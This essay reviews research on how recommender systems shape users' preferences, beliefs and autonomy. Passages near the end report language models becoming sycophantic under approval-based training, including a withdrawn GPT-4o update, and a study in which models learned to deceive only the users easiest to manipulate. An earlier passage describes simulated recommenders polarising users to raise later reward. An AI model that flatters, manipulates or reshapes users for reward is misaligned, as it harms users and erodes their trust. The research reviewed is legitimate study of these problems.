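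Changing the tone of a feed seems to work better than changing its political balance. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimated that each change equalled at least three years of the long-run growth in American polarisation.

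In a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternative rankings, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. The test ran between September 2024 and February 2025. The alternative rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations on average, and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The Facebook experiment could not have ruled out an effect that small.

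These experiments support the claim that feeds can change political feelings, but the changes are small. They also give some reason to doubt that a strong loop exists, because six months of altered ranking did not have a much larger effect than one week, as one might expect if it did. This comparison is rough because the interventions differed and Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones.

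### Does the loop close?

When an experimenter fixes the ranking, a person's reaction no longer fully determines what they see next, so the feedback loop is partly broken. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by using X's own feeds in 2023. They assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks.

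Among the roughly 1,200 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and people kept following them. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

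This is the best evidence so far for a second-order effect on beliefs. The software changed what people saw, and people responded by changing whom they followed, which shaped their later feeds even without the algorithm. But the evidence doesn't fit the paper's political example very well. The shift went in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, rather than moving users apart towards their own extremes, and people's hostility to the other party did not change. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain part of the asymmetry.

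*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests the mechanism more directly, with a model and controlled experiments. Combining personalisation with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more ideologically extreme items, though people may read such items without coming to believe them.

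A feedback loop that levels off after a modest shift fits the evidence better than one that keeps growing, so the idea that nothing stops the drift looks like the weakest part of the argument. People also see friends, other media and posts they dislike, and recommenders respond to a return to moderate content as readily as to a move away from it. Extreme posts don't always get more clicks, either. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

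### Rewards that keep people coming back

To explain how software changes what users want, Burr and colleagues start from variable rewards, which arrive unpredictably. When someone pulls down on a phone screen to refresh it, a new notification may or may not appear, much as a slot machine may or may not pay out. Suppose that one refresh in five brings a notification, which is worth 1 to the user. The user learns to expect 0.2 per refresh, so a notification exceeds the expectation by 0.8 and an empty screen falls short by 0.2. Neuroscientists call this difference a reward-prediction error, and certain dopamine-releasing cells in the brain appear to signal it. An unpredictable reward keeps producing these errors, whereas a reward that always came would soon stop producing them.

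Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman also borrow the term "failure mode" from the neuroscientist David Redish, who uses it for a way that a normally useful system can go wrong. The brain's opioid receptors help people recognise things of value, but heroin stimulates them directly and produces euphoria when nothing valuable has happened, even if the reward system is not defective. Burr and his colleagues ask whether personalised rewards could exploit similar weaknesses. The comparison shows at most that this is possible, since a notification reaches the brain through the eyes and ears like any other event.

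Learning about rewards is also different from wanting them more. A person who opens an app more often because they discovered it is fun has updated a belief about its payoff. Their utilities change only if past use makes them value further use more or leaves them with a craving. Both kinds of change can increase use, so counting hours of use cannot distinguish them.

Burr and colleagues wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to settle the matter" of whether social media can be addictive. One study they cite found signs of addiction to Facebook, but it looked only at students and used criteria adapted from those for substance dependence. The World Health Organization has since added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases, but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media.

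Some of the best evidence since then comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, they paid some to use social media less for a few weeks. This group still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that using it now increases the desire to use it later. Others received a tool for setting their own limits and reduced their use by about 16%. People with perfect self-control would have little reason to want such a tool. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

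That is a large share, but it is not a rate of addiction. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found in 2025 that 18% of a sample of Instagram users considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Mild loss of control therefore seems common and clinical addiction rare. Neither study isolates the recommender's effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but people may use a feed more simply because it is better.

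### A side effect or an incentive

So far the software has changed its users only by accident, but software that earns its reward over a longer period can earn more by changing them. In a made-up example, a news site can show a reader either a sober report or an angry column on each of two days. The reader clicks the report with probability 0.5 and the column with probability 0.4. However, seeing the column on the first day gives the reader a taste for it, which raises the probability of clicking it the next day to 0.8.

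| First day | Second day | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Report | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Report | Column | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Column | Report | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Column | Column | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A program that maximises each day's clicks separately shows the report on both days. A program that maximises the two-day total shows the column first because it changes the reader's taste, even though the column is less likely than the report to get a click that day. If the column had a 0.6 chance of a click from the start, the first program would show it too, and the reader's taste would change in the same way, but as the side effect that Burr and colleagues describe.

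Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh analysed this difference with a causal influence diagram, in which points represent decisions, facts about the world and rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. As Carroll and colleagues explain, a system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. A recommended post affects the user's later state of mind, which affects later clicks. If the system maximises the sum of its rewards over time, a path runs from its decision through that state to its reward. If it counts only the immediate click, there is no such path, because the later state comes after the reward.

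Evans and Kasirzadeh also simulated a recommender with a long horizon. It learned to polarise its artificial users early on so that it could reliably satisfy their new tastes later. This shows that ordinary learning methods can find this strategy, but the two researchers had designed the users so that recommendations could polarise them. Real users may be harder to change, and a system with an incentive to polarise them may lack the data or training to do so.

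Yahoo's news program credited each article only with its own click, so its reward gave it no incentive to change users in ways that would increase their later engagement. That doesn't fully protect users, even from these changes. If engineers judge a months-long A/B test by how many users stay, they may select a version that changes people's habits, although no version plans to do so.

Carroll and colleagues describe ways to remove or hide the incentive, such as training a system on a model in which its recommendations have no effect on the user's state. Another approach is to compare how users change with how they would have changed without the recommender, since people's tastes change anyway and news ought to change their beliefs. But hiding the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. If polarising posts get more clicks now, a system that doesn't account for later effects will still show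 them.

### Negative feedback as a remedy

Burr and colleagues suggest countering positive feedback loops with negative feedback. A recommender could occasionally add opposing opinions to a narrow news feed. For people at risk of addiction, it could make its content less rewarding or limit how much they use it.

One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested added news until it made up as much as 15% of the feed, whatever the reader's views. Adding a fixed amount of variety is not strictly feedback. A corrective feedback loop would add more variety as the reader drifted further, much as a thermostat adds heat as a room cools. The company would therefore have to estimate how extreme or how addicted each person was, and many people would reasonably object.

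The paper itself raises several objections. One is paternalism, since a company that corrects people's reading may fail to treat them as capable of deciding for themselves. Limits that users set voluntarily, like those in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, largely avoid this problem. People may also not want the added content. Members of a minority may value a space where they can talk without hostile criticism, even if it looks like a filter bubble from outside.

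Stray and colleagues found some evidence of this downside in their experiment. People with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. Most of the decline came from the rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The news ranking was one of only two that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and it did not significantly worsen people's experiences.

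Another objection is that opposing views may backfire and strengthen the beliefs they challenge. Brendan Nyhan, who later led the Facebook study, and Jason Reifler reported this effect in 2010 when they corrected political misperceptions. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. But correcting a fact differs from filling a feed with opponents' posts, and Piccardi and colleagues note that field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both rises and falls in polarisation. The risk of backfire seems too uncertain to rule out the remedy, but it is a good reason to test each version.

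Companies may also lose revenue if their recommenders become less compelling, though perhaps less than Burr and colleagues feared. With the altered rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. These figures cover only computer use and measure time rather than revenue, but they suggest that platforms could make some improvements without losing much revenue. Limits on compulsive use are different because they work by reducing use.

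### What regulators require

Regulators have begun to act on addictive design, mostly without banning particular features. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. It also requires them to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

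New York went further for children in a 2024 law that prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks posts using data about the user. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. It applies whether or not the software was built to change its users, so a regulator does not have to prove that a platform meant to addict anyone.

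## What clicks reveal, and what steering does to autonomy

People who set limits on their phone use are trying to prevent choices they expect to make later. A record of what they opened, and for how long, would include those choices but not the wish to avoid them. Burr and colleagues see this kind of conflict as a reason not to infer what people want from what they do.

The practice they criticise has its roots in economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed working out people's preferences from their choices. Someone who takes coffee when tea costs the same has revealed a preference for coffee. With enough choices, an observer could reconstruct the person's utility function without asking them anything. Companies that collect clicks rely on much the same inference. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman argue that whether the inference is sound matters a great deal morally. It hardly matters to the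 companies commercially, because a program that predicts the next click is rewarded whether or not the last click expressed what the user wanted.

Software can record only what users do. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman trace actions to two kinds of process, a fast one driven by habit and emotion and a slower, deliberate one. Because either can lead to the same click, Burr and colleagues suggest that programs that learn from clicks may be "not learning what users really want, but rather what they cannot resist", and they offer two pieces of evidence.

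### Regretted hours and tempting headlines

The first comes from Moment, an iPhone app that tracks screen time and shared its users' ratings with the campaign group Time Well Spent. Burr and colleagues report that people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day and 64% of them regretted using it. They add that people appear to spend the most time on the apps they regret most.

The data are weaker than this suggests. According to the Internet Health Report, Moment asked people "Are you happy with your time spent?", which is not quite asking about regret. The 59 minutes a day on Facebook was the average for unhappy users only, while happy users spent 22 minutes. People who install an app to track their screen time probably worry about it more than others do, and few of them gave ratings. Thrive Global's *the apps that make us happiest* reported that about 20,000 people, or 4% of Moment's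 users, did so in an earlier round. Users in that round also spent a lot of time on Skype and FaceTime, but rated them well.

Quartz's *your apps are making you miserable* adds that, across all of 2017, happy users didn't spend more time than unhappy users on any app with at least 1,000 ratings. If this was also true of useful apps, the pattern may have more to do with screen time in general than with recommenders. Still, many people were unhappy with time they had chosen to spend, which shows that use doesn't always reflect preference.

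The second piece of evidence is an earlier experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini (2012), reported in *What Makes Us Click?*. They took stories from the BBC's main page and paired each one that reached the site's most-clicked list with one from the same day that did not. Their program gave every word a weight and scored a story by adding up the weights of the words in its title and short description. It set the weights so that the more popular story in each pair tended to score higher. They did the same for five other outlets. On new pairs, the models mostly picked the more popular story over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

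They then used the BBC model to score a year of top stories from 33 outlets. The Daily Mirror came first, followed by the Daily Mail and the Sun, and the BBC came 25th. Burr and colleagues ask why these readers don't read the tabloids. They suggest that perhaps people don't go looking for such material but can't resist it when they see it.

The result has less dramatic explanations. Hensinger and colleagues warn that their model captures why people click an article, not why they choose an outlet. Someone may go to the BBC because they trust it, then click the liveliest headline there. The Daily Telegraph and the Guardian also ranked far above the BBC, so the model was not just detecting trash. Among the BBC's own stories, it scored politics above entertainment. However, a related study by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers*, found that public-affairs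 content made articles less appealing to 12 of 14 audiences. The model also did not account for pictures or for differences among BBC readers. Most importantly, nobody asked the readers whether they were glad they had clicked, so the experiment cannot separate temptation from ordinary interest.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

One response is to build software that allows for the possibility that its goal is wrong. Burr and colleagues discuss one such method, inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2017. Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind, and it can fail in situations they did not foresee. In one example from the 2017 paper, the designer of a simulated robot's reward considers grass and dirt paths but forgets that the robot may encounter lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk straight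 across the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original setting. Since that evidence doesn't cover lava, a cautious robot goes round it.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman describe an agent that estimates the user's goal by observing behaviour. This fits cooperative inverse reinforcement learning better than inverse reward design, where the main evidence is the reward that the designer wrote. The difference matters for recommenders because their difficulty lies in interpreting users' behaviour.

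Suppose the news site's software is now designed to serve the reader. It is given the report's value to them (+3), but not whether they want celebrity stories (+3 each) or merely find them hard to resist (-1 each). It initially assigns each explanation a probability of 0.5. As before, the reader clicks the report with probability 0.2 and the celebrity story with probability 0.5.

- If the software were sure that the reader wanted the story, it would expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from showing it, compared with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from the report, and would show the story.
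- With its actual uncertainty, it expects 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (-1)) = 0.5 from the story, and shows the report.

The software is more careful because it is uncertain whether the reader wanted the story or merely gave in, but more clicks won't resolve that uncertainty. If a click has probability 0.5 under either explanation, then software that starts by giving each explanation probability 0.5 will still do so after a thousand clicks. It needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose it asks whether the story was worth reading, and a reader who wanted it says yes with probability 0.8, while one who merely gave in says yes with probability 0.4. A yes raises the probability that the reader wanted it to 2/3, and a no lowers it to 1/4.

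### Which self, and which person?

Burr and colleagues doubt that uncertainty alone would be enough. If two decision-making systems produce a person's choices, a program has to align with one of them, and behaviour does not reveal which one deserves priority. The person may not know their own goals, or may have no settled goal. Always siding with deliberation would be hasty, because someone who plans to study every evening but keeps watching comedy instead may have made a bad plan.

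Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan developed the first worry into a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In the model, users have an impulsive side and a side that weighs lasting value. Either can keep them on a platform, so they may stay longer because the content has improved or because it has become harder to put down. A platform that maximises engagement can therefore make its users worse off, and users who foresee this may leave. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

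In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what users engage with to what they say they prefer. They asked Twitter users about posts from their own algorithmic and chronological feeds. The users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Ranking by stated preference would have reduced angry and hostile material, but might also have shown people more posts they agreed with.

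Software that serves two people has a further problem when their interests conflict, as in a ride-sharing app, where the driver wants a high fare and the passenger a low one. Burr and colleagues conclude that Russell's approach would not work here, because the software has to favour one side. This is a little too strong. If the passenger would pay up to £20 and the driver would accept as little as £12, both gain from any fare in between. But the software still has to divide the £8 difference, and the company probably wants some of it too. Even perfect knowledge of both people's preferences would not settle how to divide it, because that requires a principle of fairness.

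### Assistants that people can talk to

Burr and colleagues wrote that people could not converse with this kind of software and had to communicate through clicks and similar signals. That is no longer true, since someone can now tell an assistant that they want to read less celebrity news, even if they often click on it. This gives the software evidence about what they want that their clicks don't provide.

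But developers also train assistants on people's approval. Usually, people compare or rate answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. A rating takes more thought than a click, but it still measures only how good an answer seems at the time, so people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them. Researchers call the resulting flattery "sycophancy".

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People who tried the update in A/B tests had seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI's mistake closely resembles the news site's, except that it involved users' approval instead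 of their clicks.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery affects people. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. People therefore gave higher ratings to the model that served them worse, at least if one thinks that people in a quarrel benefit from hearing the other side.

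Training a language model on users' approval can also teach it to single out the people who are easiest to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may differ from simulated ones, but the result is a reason not to judge an assistant by its average behaviour.

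### Acting on one's own desires, and having real options

Even software with fully accurate information about what a person wanted could steer them in objectionable ways. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of autonomy, which most understand as the ability to govern one's own behaviour. Burr and colleagues contrast two families of accounts of autonomy.

Harry Frankfurt distinguishes desires about things, such as wanting to watch another video, from higher-order desires about those desires, such as wishing not to want to watch another. On his account, a person acts autonomously if the desire that moves them is one they want to be moved by. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning is therefore acting autonomously if they are content with the habit, but not if they hate it. Nudges look suspicious on this account because they often influence people without their awareness, before they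 can ask whether an action fits their higher-order desires.

Relational accounts, such as Catriona Mackenzie's, tie autonomy to whether a person's social and material circumstances give them real opportunities. Suppose the only local job adverts are on one social network, and a jobseeker is happy to use it. The jobseeker meets Frankfurt's condition, but on a relational account, we would still need to know whether they could realistically have done anything else.

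Each account covers cases that the other misses. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that addiction and manipulation are problems for inward-looking accounts, because a person may fully endorse a desire that someone else gave them. They also warn against setting the standard for autonomy too high. Everyone's choices depend on their surroundings, so an influence does not undermine autonomy merely because it came from outside. For example, someone who discovers a new kind of music through a recommendation has not lost autonomy.

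Autonomy and utility can therefore move separately. Burr and colleagues distinguish four combinations, which the table illustrates.

| Effect on autonomy | Effect on the user's utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes | Increases | A clear comparison of hotels helps a traveller choose a better one |
| Restricts | Increases | A good pension plan enrols employees by default, and most never consider the choice |
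| Promotes | Decreases | A viewer ignores good recommendations, browses the whole catalogue and picks a worse film |
| Restricts | Decreases | A game detects that a tired player is about to quit and offers a prize to keep them playing |

The second and third rows show why the expected-utility model isn't enough by itself. A default and a clear explanation might lead the same person to the same pension plan, with the same payoff. Both would have the same expected utility unless the model also included the value of making the choice oneself.

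### Nudges that make people think

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman ask whether a nudge that makes people less likely to choose an option always reduces their autonomy. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2017 that some nudges increase it. His "nudges to reason" prompt people to think or to respond better to evidence. In Burr and colleagues' examples, a site asks someone who is about to share an upsetting story whether they trust it enough to endorse it, or an email program suggests pausing before sending an angry message.

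Geoff Keeling objected that such nudges still fail to treat people as capable of rational deliberation. The site prompts readers to doubt the story without giving them a reason to, on the assumption that they wouldn't have doubted it otherwise.

Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish descriptive autonomy, a person's actual capacity to govern themselves, from normative autonomy, the right to be treated as someone who has that capacity. Levy's claim is mainly about the first and Keeling's about the second, so both could be right about the same prompt. The objection is much weaker when users have turned on the prompt themselves, as with limits on phone use.

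Defenders of nudging often reply that some influence is inevitable. Thaler and Sunstein argue that every choice must be presented somehow, and Burr and colleagues infer that software unavoidably nudges its users. Koralus (2025) disputes the premise in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, arguing that many ways of wording a choice lead to roughly the same decisions, and that calling every accidental arrangement "choice architecture" is like calling untouched rainforest a garden. This seems right, and it matters more for software that tests which arrangement gets the most clicks, because a page must have some layout but nobody has to choose it for its effect on behaviour.

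Koralus worries that AI agents which guide more and more decisions could become an "autocomplete for life". But without them, people may be unable to handle complicated choices. He proposes assistants that ask good questions and leave the judgement to the user, much as Socrates did. Such assistants would nudge people to reason on a large scale, but they would have to avoid flattering users even though flattery is rewarded.

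### How later writers used the framework

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi draw on the 2018 paper for their account of autonomy in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*. They describe influence ranging from benign filtering that supports good decisions, through questionable nudging, to malign manipulation and coercion. They classify encroachment on autonomy as a violation of rights, separate from any loss of utility. The default pension in the table could therefore wrong an employee even while making them richer, though one might doubt that such a mild default violates anyone's rights.

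Milano and colleagues also criticise solutions that give users more settings, because these shift responsibility onto people who may lack the time or knowledge to protect themselves. They object that most research considers only the person who receives a recommendation and neglects providers and society, a gap the earlier ride-sharing example also suggested.

Bonicalzi and colleagues cite the 2018 paper repeatedly and extend its concerns to identity. A recommender assigns people to categories such as "fan of true crime" and shows them matching material, so a minor interest can become part of how they see themselves. Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest asking users which categories fit, but admit that people are often poor judges of their own motives. Recommendations may weaken critical thinking by repeating the same views, or strengthen it by filtering out unreliable sources.

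Keeling and Burr made the most direct extension, in their chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's 2022 collection. Since programs may lack intentions, Keeling and Burr look at what happens to the user instead of at what the manipulator intends. They argue that wrongful influence damages "mental integrity", the set of conditions a person needs to make choices that are authentically their own:

- **Optionality:** the person has options that allow them to pursue worthwhile goals. Coercion attacks this.
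- **Accurate representation:** the person can predict the results of their actions reasonably well. Deception attacks this.
- **Value alignment:** the person's values fit what is good for them, given who they are and their relationships. Manipulation attacks this.

In their casino example, the friend who was invited to play loses £100 and decides to stop. The next morning, software sends her a £25 free bet to win the money back, which makes an unlikely outcome seem likely. She wins it back, and as her cursor moves to close the window, another free bet appears. She plays on and eventually loses £250. Keeling and Burr say the second bet reduces her optionality, even though it adds an option, because they judge optionality by whether her options help her pursue worthwhile goals.

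This explains well why the casino wrongs her even if no one intended to exploit her in particular. The third condition is harder to apply. In AI research, value alignment means fitting a machine's goals to people's values, whereas here it means fitting people's values to what is objectively good for them. A company that tried to enforce that condition would need to know what is good for each user, and would face the same charge of paternalism that Keeling brought against nudges to reason.

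### Can a ranking program be a moral agent?

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can itself do something wrong, as it might by restricting someone's autonomy. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state by itself and can adapt the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no feelings or intentions. Burr and colleagues observe that recommenders meet these conditions.

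Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. People can hold a program accountable by repairing, removing or deleting it, but it does not deserve blame or punishment. They hope the distinction will help with harms that many people and machines cause together, where no single person is clearly at fault.

Burr and colleagues have reservations, since a moral agent must arguably also be morally responsible, and many animals would meet the conditions too, though people don't normally regard them as moral agents. Some philosophers also hold that only a being whose own interests matter morally can be a moral agent, and Burr and colleagues find it implausible that current software is such a being. One could therefore accept that machines might become moral agents but deny that today's recommenders are.

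Their argument doesn't depend on whether a program or the people who built it are responsible for the harm it does. A casino program that keeps an addicted player at the table harms that player either way. Responsibility matters more in deciding how to respond. Burr and colleagues mention the possibility of censuring a program without punishing the company that runs it. That would work poorly when the company chose the program's goal, because the company could delete the program and give its replacement the same goal.
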